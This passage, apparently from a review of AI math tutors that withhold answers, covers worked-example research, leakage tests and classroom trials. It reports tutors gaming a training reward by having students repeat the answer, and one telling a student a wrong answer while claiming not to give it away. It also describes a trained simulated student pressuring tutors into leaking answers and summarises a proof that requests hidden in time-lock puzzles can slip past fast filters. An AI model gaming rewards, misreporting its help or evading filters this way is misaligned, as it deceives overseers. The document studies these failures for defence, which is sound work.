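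Comparisons with tutored practice are more relevant here, since a student who can't get a worked example still gets hints. *The efficiency of worked examples compared to erroneous examples, tutored problem solving* (McLaren, van Gog and colleagues, 2015) reports two classroom experiments in chemistry that found no difference in test results between worked examples and other methods, including tutored problems. But students who studied worked examples needed 46% to 69% less time. *The worked-example effect* reports a similar reduction in time from adding examples to a Cognitive Tutor, an older kind of tutoring program. Blocking worked examples may therefore slow students down, even if they eventually learn just as much.

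The 98% completion rate doesn't reflect this drawback, because the scripted honest students asked for hints and then for help with a single step, but never for a worked example. A real student who asked for one in order to learn would look exactly like a student trying to get around the filter.

Muttineni and colleagues also assume that a student can use the worked solution the tutor shows. Reed, Dempster and Ettinger (1985), in *Usefulness of analogous solutions for solving algebra word problems*, tested this with college algebra students. In their first experiment, seeing a solution didn't help students solve even equivalent problems. Solutions did help with equivalent problems when students could consult them as they worked, or when the solutions were more detailed, but not with problems that required a change to the method. In a chat, the solution stays on the screen, so the assumption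 is reasonable for renumbered variants. In another experiment, students relied too much on filling the "slots" of an equation, and someone could get the bus fare that way without understanding it.

*Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* reports that in subjects with clear rules, worked examples can hold back students who are already proficient. The ledger has no mastery estimate, so it treats these students the same as beginners.

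IES suggests withdrawing examples gradually, by leaving more and more of the later steps to the student. The release rule would block many of these partial examples too. If the tutor works out the total distance in a variant and leaves the fare to the student, the example has already shown multiplication and addition. The fare is another multiplication, so the closure contains the final answer. Separate types for "distance from speed and time" and "cost from distance and price" would avoid this mistake but make parsing harder.

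Some evidence favors withholding solutions. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) had 400 adults practise writing equations for fenced areas. After each attempt, participants saw the correct answer alone, saw it with a general or personalized explanation, or chatted with a tutor that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions. Those with the tutor corrected 64% of their errors during the chat. On test questions similar to the practice problems, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who read explanations. They also found the session less frustrating, although it took nearly twice as long. The explanations came after an attempt at the same problem, so the experiment doesn't show that guiding questions work better than studying an example before trying a similar problem.

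Official guidance in England also favors withholding. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards. Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) reports that, under these standards, products should not give "complete worked examples by default". The words "by default" suggest that teachers could allow them.

For ungraded practice, a tutor should probably let beginners see a worked variant and then have them solve the original problem. But on graded homework, the teacher may need to know whether the student can find the method alone. Kadir's filter can treat the two cases differently because it can be given permission, for a particular problem, to show an example with the same structure. The ledger's release rule has no such exception, and raising τ wouldn't create one.

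### Privacy and second accounts

The ledger stores graphs, results and coded patterns instead of conversations. A teacher can see how much of a solution the tutor has disclosed without reading what the student wrote. The ledger is less intrusive than a transcript, but it still records where a particular student struggled and how often the tutor refused a request. Deleting each entry after the homework deadline would limit the privacy risk, but it would also let a student ask about the same problem again later.

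Some courses may not need a record for each student. A full worked variant of an assigned problem fails the release rule no matter what the tutor has disclosed before, so a filter could recognize it from a shared list of those problems. In the live test, such a filter would have stopped the variants that the ledger caught. A record for each student is necessary only for adding up partial disclosures, and the ledger did no better at this than the session filter.

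A student with two accounts has two separate ledgers. Northcutt, Ho and Chuang (2015), in *Detecting and Preventing "Multiple-Account" Cheating in Massive Open Online Courses*, found that some people in Harvard and MIT online courses used one account to collect answers and another to submit them. They estimated that 1,237 certificates had been earned this way, or 1.3% of those in the 69 courses where they detected it. The rate was 0.1% in science and math courses that, for at least half of their questions, withheld solutions until the deadline or gave each student different numbers, compared with 1.2% in other science and math courses. Students given different numbers can't copy a result, but they can still apply the method from a worked variant.

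School logins would make second accounts harder to create, but students could still ask a classmate or another chatbot, and the ledger can only record what its own tutor reveals.

### Subjects without a solution graph

Word problems suit the ledger because each step has a number that software can compare. Muttineni and colleagues say that proofs, code and essays would need their own ways of building a graph. A programming exercise has many correct solutions with different structures, and two programs that look alike can do different things. An essay has no final answer to protect, and it would be hard to measure how much of an argument a student could derive from a tutor's comments.

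Blocking examples may also do more harm in such subjects. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* cites research on legal and clinical cases in which both beginners and advanced students benefited from worked examples, possibly because these skills take longer to learn. A law tutor that withheld every analysis resembling the assigned case could therefore deprive even advanced students of useful examples.

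## Reviewing replies, reasoning first or training the tutor

The ledger stops a revealing draft and replaces it with a guiding question. A designer could also have a model rewrite the draft, have the tutor model plan its reply before writing it, or train the tutor model to produce fewer revealing drafts. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tests these three remedies against the same attacks.

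### A student trained to push

The tutors helped with 240 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Each tutor received the problem, its final answer and instructions never to reveal that answer. Three were small, ordinary chat models from 2024: Qwen-7B, Llama-8B and Qwen-32B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Three other models had extra training as tutors.

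A conversation counted as a leak if the tutor stated the final answer at any point. A program searched each reply for the answer's digits, and a judge model, Llama-70B, then decided whether the flagged replies really gave the answer away. On 30 examples, the judge agreed well with two people (kappa of 0.81). Like the measure in the MWPTutor test, this rule does not count leaked steps.

The first simulated students were models instructed to get the answer out of the tutor. They made a poor test because they often solved the problem themselves, which ended the conversation. With Qwen-32B this happened 75% of the time, so the tutor leaked the answer in only 4% of conversations. The researchers then trained a student model on conversations, covering 1,000 other problems, in which the student kept pressing for the answer through demands, emotional appeals and persuasion. Against that student,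 the same tutor leaked the answer in 70% of conversations. Low leak rates from tests with cooperative simulated students, such as the SocraticRepair comparison, are therefore weak evidence of how a tutor responds to a determined student.

### Review and reasoning

In the review remedy, the tutor model writes a draft and a judge model checks whether it contains the answer. If it does, another model call rewrites the draft, and the student sees the new version. In the reasoning remedy, the tutor model writes a note on how to guide the student, which the student doesn't see, and then writes the reply. The table shows the share of conversations in which the tutor leaked the answer to the trained student.

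| Tutor model | No protection | Review and rewriting | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 82% | 61% | 38% |
| Llama-8B | 34% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen-32B | 70% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen-72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |

Both remedies worked very well except on Qwen-7B. Size alone didn't prevent leaks, since Qwen-72B leaked more than Qwen-32B in every column. For Llama-8B, a set of messages that another model had written in advance was a harder test than the trained student. Those messages got the answer in 52% of conversations without a remedy and in 11% to 12% with either one.

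Reasoning first may help because a model that starts writing immediately can drift into a calculation, and once it has written "20% of 450 is", the answer is most likely to come next. A plan lets it choose a question before it starts writing. But the reasoning tutor's instructions also repeated the ban on revealing the answer three more times, so the plan may not account for all of the improvement.

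The researchers also tested Qwen-7B on other subjects. On multiple-choice questions in law, philosophy, economics and health, it leaked in 88% of conversations without protection, 61% with review and 10% with reasoning. On programming exercises, where a leak meant code that passed the exercise's tests, reasoning reduced the rate from 88% to 41%. The programming tutor often began with proper guidance, added pieces of code as the student kept asking, then assembled them into a working program.

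Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 without either remedy, and it leaked 4.58% of the time. They describe this as a share of responses, but it exactly matches 11 of the 240 conversations. The rate is far below those of the smaller models, though *SHAPE* found that GPT-5 gave way to pressure in about a quarter of cases when it had only instructions. The scoring missed some help that went too far. In one conversation, GPT-5 told the student that the answer lay between 9 and 11, which leaves at most three whole numbers to try. Kadir's filter also had trouble catching this kind of leak.

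The study didn't measure the quality of the hints, so it doesn't show how much either remedy reduces useful help. The untrained simulated students reached the answer about as often with the remedies as without them, but they had the correct answer in their instructions and didn't need any hints. Their results therefore don't show whether the hints stayed useful.

### When the reviewer is weak

Review lowered the leak rate by 66 percentage points for Qwen-32B but by only 21 for Qwen-7B. The judge probably didn't cause this difference. Zhao and colleagues use the same symbol for the judge that reviewed drafts and the judge that scored the results, which suggests that Llama-70B did both. In that case, a draft that passed review would normally pass scoring too, so nearly all the remaining leaks must have come from rewrites that still contained the answer. The researchers don't specify which model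 rewrote the drafts, but the results make sense if each tutor model rewrote its own.

A small model can struggle to remove an answer from a draft reply. Given the draft "He made $90", it might produce "I can't tell you that he made $90." Nothing checks the rewrite, so the student would still see the answer.

Small failures also add up over a conversation, because a student who doesn't get the answer keeps asking. If each rewrite has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others, a conversation that needs five rewrites leaks the answer with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If each has a 1% chance, the probability of a leak is about 5%. A moderate difference in rewriting skill could therefore explain most of the gap between 61% and 4%.

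A second check, on the rewritten reply, would limit the damage. Even a search for digits would catch the rewrite above, and the student could then get a prepared fallback reply, as Kadir's filter sends after the first failure. A weak judge is harder to compensate for, because drafts that it wrongly passes never reach the rewriting step. Kadir's panel of judge models missed most of the leaks that people found. If Llama-70B both reviewed and scored the replies, the scores also leave out leaks that it tends to miss, so 4% may be too optimistic.

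### A proof about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, in some cases, no filter weaker than the model it guards is good enough. Their proof concerns filters that don't have enough computing time, unlike the proof by Amer and colleagues, which concerned rules that no algorithm can decide.

It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The usual puzzle asks for

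f(r) = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

The solver starts with r, squares it t times, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. The number n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and anyone who knows them can take a shortcut. Say n = 55, r = 2 and t = 10. Without the primes, the solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker knows that 55 = 5 × 11, so they can divide 2¹⁰ by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which leaves 24, and then divide 2²⁴ by 55, which leaves 16. The shortcut saves nothing with numbers this small, but it saves an enormous amount of time when n has hundreds of digits and t is in the billions.

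An attacker can lock a forbidden request inside such a puzzle and hide the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking message. When a language model writes text, random numbers determine which of the likely words it picks. The attacker uses the locked request in place of those random numbers, so the message looks like any other. The model that receives it recovers the numbers from the wording, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that has to run much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time and can't tell the message from an ordinary one.

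The proof shows that there is a model for which no fast filter can work. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent messages vary a lot, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. The model also has to look for hidden requests and obey them. Ball and colleagues accept that such a model is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. A school's tutor is unlikely to contain a model like this.

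The same gap exists in cruder forms. A tutor model can read encoded text or a second language that a lightweight request guard can't, as happened with Maiorano's text patterns in Portuguese.

Ball and colleagues also prove that for any model, there is a similar one whose harmful replies no practical output filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. In their proof, a reply counts as harmful because of a puzzle hidden inside it. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize.

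Answer leaks are among the easier cases for a filter. A filter can hold the reference solution, so it can look for the 90 without being able to solve the problem. A leak also has to be readable by the student, who couldn't extract an answer that no practical program could, unless the student and the tutor shared a secret key. Hints that narrow the search too far are harder to catch, but for reasons unrelated to cryptography.

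### A penalty for leaking

Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make a model safe and that judgment has to be part of the model. For a tutor, that means training the model to withhold answers.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained TutorRL-7B, one of the three trained tutors in the study above. They started from Qwen-7B and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The tutor held eight conversations about each problem with a simulated student. After each one, the student tried the same problem eight times with the conversation still in view. The reward was

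r = s + (a − 1)λ

where s is the share of those attempts that were correct, a is 1 if a judge model accepted the conversation on every check and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty.

Suppose the student always succeeds after being told the answer and succeeds half the time after good hints. With λ at 0.25, the average reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for telling and 0.5 for hinting, so training favors telling. With λ at 0.75, the reward for telling falls to 0.25, so training favors hinting.

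The judge checked for leaks and for teaching style. It rejected a tutor that gave the full answer at the start, revealed all the key steps in one message, or went through the whole solution without involving the student. The tutor could still confirm correct work and explain more when the student didn't understand. The table shows results on 500 new problems, with a different judge model.

| Tutor | Conversations with a leak | Rise in student's success, in percentage points |
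|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B before training | 29.3% | 11.3 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o with instructions only | 35.2% | 33.1 |

Training tripled the leak rate when there was no penalty for leaks. With a penalty, the tutor leaked less than it had before training, and the student still improved more. However, success on the same problem is a weak measure of learning.

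Leak rates were much higher in later tests. The student that Zhao and colleagues trained got the answer from TutorRL-7B in 83% of conversations, about the same as the 82% for Qwen-7B, though it needed more turns (8.7 on average, compared with 6.3). TutorRL-7B was trained only with a student whose instructions recommended cooperating, so it had little chance to learn to resist pressure. The other two trained tutors, MathDial-SFT and SocraticLM, were trained to imitate tutoring conversations, and both leaked the answer 70% of the time.

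Macina and colleagues tested TutorRL-7B with a cooperative student but a stricter leak rule, and also found leaks in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for its base model. A conversation that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues print as a good example helps explain these leaks. In the problem, someone means to square a number but presses the square-root key and gets 9. The number was 81, so the correct answer is 81² = 6,561. The tutor wrongly tells the student that the answer is 81, says it isn't giving the answer away, and praises the student for repeating 81.

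Training can also make a model worse at solving problems, which matters because a tutor has to recognize mistakes. One version of TutorRL-7B dropped slightly, from 86.8% to 86.1% on GSM8K and from 75.4% to 73.6% on harder problems. Training the same base model to imitate accepted conversations lowered its scores more, to 79.5% and 66.0%. On the problem-solving part of MathTutorBench, a benchmark for tutors, the version of TutorRL-7B with λ at 0.75 fell from 87% to 79%. The survey *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) cites similar losses in factual accuracy and reasoning from training on tutoring dialogue.

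### Testing the student without the tutor's words

Macina and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward. When the student repeats the same problem with the tutor's words in view, telling it the answer raises s, and the penalty has to outweigh that gain. The reward for their own tutor, Eduardo, depends on a different test. The student gets a new problem with the same structure and can see only its own messages from the conversation. After a lesson on the coats, the new problem might involve two jackets and a 10% profit. A student that had only read "He made $90" would have nothing to help it solve the new problem.

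The student attempts the new problem 16 times before and after the lesson. If it improves, its gain is

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

where "before" and "after" are the shares of correct attempts. A student who goes from 4 correct attempts to 10 has a gain of (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. Very long replies and long hidden reasoning reduce the reward.

A judge model also checks that everything the tutor states is correct and that the tutor does not hand over the solution. If the conversation fails either check, the reward is −0.2 no matter how much the student learned. One fixed setting worked for all four model sizes, whereas TutorRL requires someone to choose λ, and *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has to balance several competing teaching goals during training.

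A tutor hands over the solution if it does any of the following:

- States the final answer before the student does
- Names the key method before the student has tried anything
- Lays out the whole path and leaves only the arithmetic

An opening message that contains the method would fail even if it were phrased as a question, such as "What is 20% of the total?" The tutor may name the method after the student has made an attempt, or demonstrate it on a different example.

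| Eduardo's size | Leaks before training | Leaks after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 17% | 31% |
| 9 billion | 23% | 25% |
| 14 billion | 98% | 32% |
| 27 billion | 9% | 9% |

The 17% is misleading, because the untrained model used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and sent the student an empty message 70% of the time. Even so, training clearly reduced leaks only in the 14-billion-parameter model. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it mainly improved the teaching. A scoring model rated Eduardo's replies above those of human teachers in 89% of cases, compared with 82% before training. Eduardo's accuracy at solving problems didn't change. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with ordinary tutoring instructions, leaked in 5% of conversations.

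The researchers also trained the smallest model without the two checks. It gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with the checks, yet the student's gain was almost the same (0.23 compared with 0.25). Under the new test, giving away the solution no longer raised the model's reward but didn't lower it either, so the model kept doing it. Explicit leak checks were therefore still necessary, although this comparison rests on one training run for each version.

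During development, some tutors got around the hidden words by telling the student the answer and asking the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's own turn. The correctness check now rejects tutors that do this. Training also had an unwanted effect: the largest model completely stopped asking students to work independently. Such requests help students over several problems, but the reward covers only one.

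Macina and colleagues didn't test Eduardo on students who push for the answer, so its 9% can't be compared with the leak rates under pressure.

### Training or a wrapper?

Training the tutor adds no computation to each reply once training is finished. Reviewing adds a call to the judge and sometimes another to rewrite the reply, and the student waits for both. With reasoning first, the model writes hidden text before the student sees the reply. Eduardo also reasons briefly. In TutorMoments, a test that replays moments from real tutoring sessions with a simulated student, Eduardo wrote about 155 hidden tokens per turn, while the other models wrote between 369 and 970.

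Training has a much higher initial cost, however. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues put one training run at about $400, not counting the work of setting it up. If review costs a tenth of a cent per reply, $400 would pay for 400,000 reviews. A class of 50 students who each send 30 messages a week for 12 weeks needs only 18,000, which would cost $18. Review is therefore cheaper for a single course, but a platform with millions of messages a month could recover the cost of training quickly.

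A wrapper is also easier to inspect. It can store each draft, the judge's verdict and the reason for it, which is how Pisan discovered that the tutor was inventing citations. A trained tutor leaves no such record of why it withheld something. Macina and colleagues had to sort one such tutor's messages into 13 kinds of teaching move to discover that it had stopped asking students to work independently.

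The biggest difference is how easy it is to change the rules. A teacher can give a wrapper a new limit for one exercise, or a mastery gate can open for one student, without affecting anyone else. Eduardo is much less flexible. When the researchers added instructions describing what TutorMoments rewards, the base model changed its teaching a lot and Eduardo hardly changed. This might make a trained tutor harder for students to persuade, but it would also frustrate a teacher who wanted it to show beginners a worked solution. Switching to a new base model would mean repeating the training, whereas most wrappers would need only some retuning.

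Those instructions also helped the strongest general models overtake Eduardo. These models scored 0.91 to 0.97 out of 1 on avoiding excessive help, compared with Eduardo's 0.86. With cooperative students, a capable model with good instructions can therefore do as well as a specially trained one.

A designer can also put a trained tutor behind a filter. The training should mean fewer drafts need rewriting, which would matter most for small models that rewrite badly. But Zhao and colleagues tested their three trained tutors without review or reasoning, so it isn't known how much a filter would have reduced the tutors' leak rates of 70% to 83%.

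## Classroom trials of guarded and unguarded tutors

People who build filters, mastery gates and trained tutors assume that students learn more when the tutor withholds the answer. To test this, researchers need to have students use a tutor and then take a test without it, because a leak rate doesn't measure learning. Very few of the studies described so far did this.

### Three ways to practise

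*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

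The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only the textbook and course notes. The other two had a chat program built on GPT-4. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Its prompt contained the problem and instructions to tutor the student and do what the student asked. GPT Tutor's prompt contained instructions to ask for the student's work first, begin with small hints and never give the full solution. It also included teachers' notes on each problem, with one or more correct solutions, common mistakes and advice on responding to them.

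An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes both prompts for a problem asking for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The teachers' notes gave a four-step solution ending in 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 and included a warning that a student might use 2 as the slope instead of 2/3. GPT Tutor therefore had a prior module containing a reference solution, but no output filter. Its prompt also allowed a hint to include the next step, which would count as a disclosure in Muttineni and colleagues' ledger.

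The table adds the estimated effects to the average scores of the group without AI. All scores are out of 100.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score | Exam difference from no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | −0.4 (−2.9 to 2.1) |

Compared with a textbook alone, the unguarded tutor, GPT Base, raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor, GPT Tutor, raised practice scores by 127% but left exam scores almost unchanged.

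Practice scores were therefore a very poor guide to learning, and so were the students' own impressions. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it. This is a reason to discount surveys that ask students whether a tool helped them learn, like the one in the CodeHelp course.

### Withholding or better information?

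The main differences between GPT Tutor and GPT Base were that GPT Tutor withheld the solution and had the teachers' notes. Because the trial had only these two tutors, it could not separate the effects of the two differences, which would require four tutors, one for each combination.

| | No teachers' notes | With teachers' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer on request | GPT Base | Not tested |
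| Withholds the answer | Not tested | GPT Tutor |

The notes mattered because GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. Given each of the 57 practice problems ten times, GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time. It reasoned wrongly in 42% of cases and made arithmetic errors in 8%.

Bastani and colleagues argue that students did worse on the exam because they used GPT Base as a crutch, not because its errors misled them. Misleading errors should have lowered exam scores most on problems similar to those GPT-4 got wrong, but the researchers found no clear sign of this for reasoning errors. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did, even though students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. This suggests that students copied answers without reading them closely. In their messages, students with GPT Base mostly just asked for the answer, which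 also fits this explanation.

I think copying is the more likely explanation for the exam loss, but GPT-4's errors may also have contributed. For problems on which GPT-4 made no errors, the estimated loss with GPT Base was 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 8.8 to a gain of 1.8. At GPT-4's average error rates, errors add about 2 points to the estimated loss. Correct notes might therefore have prevented part of the harm even if the tutor had given students the answers.

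The notes seem to explain nearly all of GPT Tutor's lead in practice scores. On problems without errors, GPT Base raised scores by an estimated 36 points and GPT Tutor by 34.

A late-2026 model would solve almost all of these problems correctly without notes, so repeating the trial today would come closer to isolating the effect of withholding answers. The result is hard to predict, because fewer students would see wrong answers but copying would also be more rewarding. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial didn't measure what students remembered weeks later.

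### Teachers as the output filter

The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) used people as output filters in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, whereas most filters in earlier sections were programs or judge models. Eedi is an online math platform whose students can chat with human tutors. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini with extra training for teaching. The trial ran for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools.

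When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. It gave 91 students a prepared hint about the likely misconception. The other 74 entered a chat, and the platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception, and instructions to guide the student without revealing the answer.

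The supervising tutor read every draft before the student could see it, then approved, edited or replaced it. Tutors had instructions to revise each message until they would be happy to send it themselves. The 17 tutors therefore acted as an output filter that could judge a student's mood as well as the text of the draft.

Tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including drafts in which they edited only one or two characters, usually to remove or change an emoji. The median edit was 59 characters, or a few words.

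Tutors most often changed a draft because of its pacing, which accounted for 44.3% of edits, or about 11% of all drafts. LearnLM often kept asking questions after the student had run out of patience. One tutor said it asked students who had the right answer to explain their reasoning when they just wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone or added a personal touch, such as greeting a student the tutor had helped before.

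Automatic filters mostly stop a model from saying too much. These human tutors often stepped in because the model was holding a student back for too long, which a filter that checks only for leaks would not detect.

The review also found five factual errors and no harmful content. But this count comes from the drafts that tutors changed, so it would exclude any error a tutor approved without noticing.

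| Share of students who | Prepared hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning because students answered that question before getting any help with it. A student could succeed when retrying the same question just because the tutor had revealed too much. Supervised LearnLM led human tutors on the next unit by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that it was better, which is encouraging, but a difference of zero is still plausible. Its lead over prepared hints was about 10 points and much more certain.

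None of these comparisons isolates the effect of withholding answers, since no group had a tutor set up to give them. No group received LearnLM's drafts without review either, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' changes contributed. Students might have learned just as much from the unreviewed drafts, or many might have given up.

Students also switched between LearnLM and human tutors from one chat to the next, so the trial could not measure the long-term effect of either. Several tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these in their own chats, the measured difference between LearnLM and human tutors would be smaller than the true one.

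Human review costs more than a judge model, though it may cost less than unassisted human tutoring. When asked for LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% of the tutors chose the ability to support several students at once. The trial didn't measure how many students one tutor could supervise.

### A guarded tutor that students ignored

No person softened the questions asked by Khanmigo, the tutor on the practice site Khan Academy. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The students were behind in math and had an extra math period each day. Randomly chosen students used Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which was set to coach them without giving answers. The others did their usual remedial work, often with other software.

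The Khan Academy group gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year. The estimated effect was 0.14 for a student who took an active part all year. These gains are similar to those from earlier studies of Khan Academy without AI, which suggests Khanmigo added little or nothing. The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so this conclusion depends on comparing different studies.

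Students rarely had a real conversation with the tutor. Although 96% tried it, the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that many students tried to get answers from Khanmigo and largely stopped using it when it refused. Students in the CodeAid and "See Solution" studies also preferred direct answers. But having to open Khanmigo in a separate tab was another obstacle in the trial, and might have led students to ignore an unguarded tutor too.

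Khan Academy has since built the tutor into its exercises, and the Tennessee results don't cover this new version. A student who asks for help before trying a problem gets little more than a small hint and encouragement, but after a wrong answer the tutor appears automatically and offers to work through the problem. Sal Khan, the organization's founder, also plans to let a corrected answer count towards finishing an exercise if the student used the tutor after the mistake. These changes make help depend on an attempt, as GPT Tutor's prompt did, and give students a reason to accept the tutor's help.

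### A course assistant followed by lower grades

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) reported worse results from the University of Maryland. The trial covered 2,379 students and 30 instructors in the fall of 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would add an AI assistant to the course website.

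The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructor selected. Its default mode, direct instruction, gave students answers immediately, and its other mode, tutor mode, guided them towards an answer. Only two instructors had tutor mode on at the end of the term, so this was mostly a trial of an unguarded assistant.

Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections where students had access to the assistant than in sections of the same course without it. A drop of that size would move an average student to about the 36th percentile. Recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

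Low use of the assistant makes these results weaker evidence against unguarded assistants than they appear. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and around 40% of those had a single session. Use was concentrated in one or two science and math courses. Bartanen argues that it is not believable that the tool caused such large effects with so little use.

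A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that the assistant affected only the people who used it, and that 15% of students in the matched sections did. To lower the average grade by 0.37 standard deviations, it would have had to lower each user's grade by

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations,

enough to take an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. For participation, the same calculation gives six standard deviations, which is absurd.

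If the difference is real, something other than direct use must therefore explain most of it. Liu and colleagues say readers should consider the wider AI environment, and students did have other AI tools. For instance, an instructor who promoted the assistant might have made students more comfortable using ChatGPT, and the assistant's records wouldn't include that use.

Chance is another possible explanation, because the researchers randomized 30 instructors, not 2,379 students. A few strict graders in one group could shift the average. An instructor who set fewer online quizzes would also lower the participation figure, regardless of how students used AI.

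A conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, adds to the abstract that the loss across all courses was 0.29 standard deviations and was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The working paper had already stated that its results concern the assistant as the instructors configured it and don't establish the effects of a tutor that guides students. Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the paper, said in Palmer (2026), *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university has paused its plan to offer the assistant across campus.

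The students' requests are more informative than their grades. About 74% asked for information, explanations or solutions, 11% concerned practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% sought feedback on the student's own work. A filter that blocked solutions could have affected many requests in the first group, but the figures don't separate requests for solutions from requests for explanations, and a student who asks for an explanation of a lecture isn't trying to avoid an exercise.

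### Students who did use the tutor

Liu released a second study that month, with more hopeful results. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes how a district in Arizona gave 6,000 middle-school students access to Goblins, a math practice site. Teachers chose the problems, and an AI tutor helped students step by step, using text, a shared whiteboard or speech. "Step by step" could mean a hint for each step or a full worked solution, so Goblins can't be clearly classified as a guarded or unguarded tutor.

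Students who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end math test than similar students who used it less or not at all. The study can't show that Goblins caused the difference, because more motivated students may have practised more and would have done better anyway. Accelerate, the nonprofit that commissioned the study, hopes to fund a randomized trial.

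Half of the students reached two problems a week. Liu suspects that speech helped, because students could talk to a cartoon of their own teacher in several languages. Teachers also assigned the work, whereas students in Maryland had to decide to open the assistant. But only 6% used Goblins for at least half an hour a week.

A trial with nearly 800 high-school students in Taiwan gives better evidence about what can help students who already use a tutor. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes the trial, a five-month after-school Python course in which every student had the same AI tutor, designed not to give away answers. Half the students worked through a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard. For the other half, a separate program chose the next problem based on how they answered, how often they revised their code and how they talked to the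 tutor.

The students with personalized sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam taken without devices, according to AEI's *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*. Beginners gained most. They spent longer on the work and made more attempts, but didn't finish more problems or get harder ones.

The program that chose the problems is a prior module much like the policy that Tio and colleagues trained on simulated students, and in this trial the approach worked with real students. Since both groups had a tutor that withheld answers, the result is evidence for sequencing but doesn't show whether withholding helped. It suggests that a designer with limited time might gain more from choosing better problems than from making a strict filter slightly stricter.

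The popular conversions of these effects into months of school are unreliable. The Python researchers equated 0.15 standard deviations with six to nine months, while Accelerate equated 0.11 with about three months. Angel Chung, who invented the Python tutor, acknowledged that her conversion was "not a perfect estimate."

### The comparison that is missing

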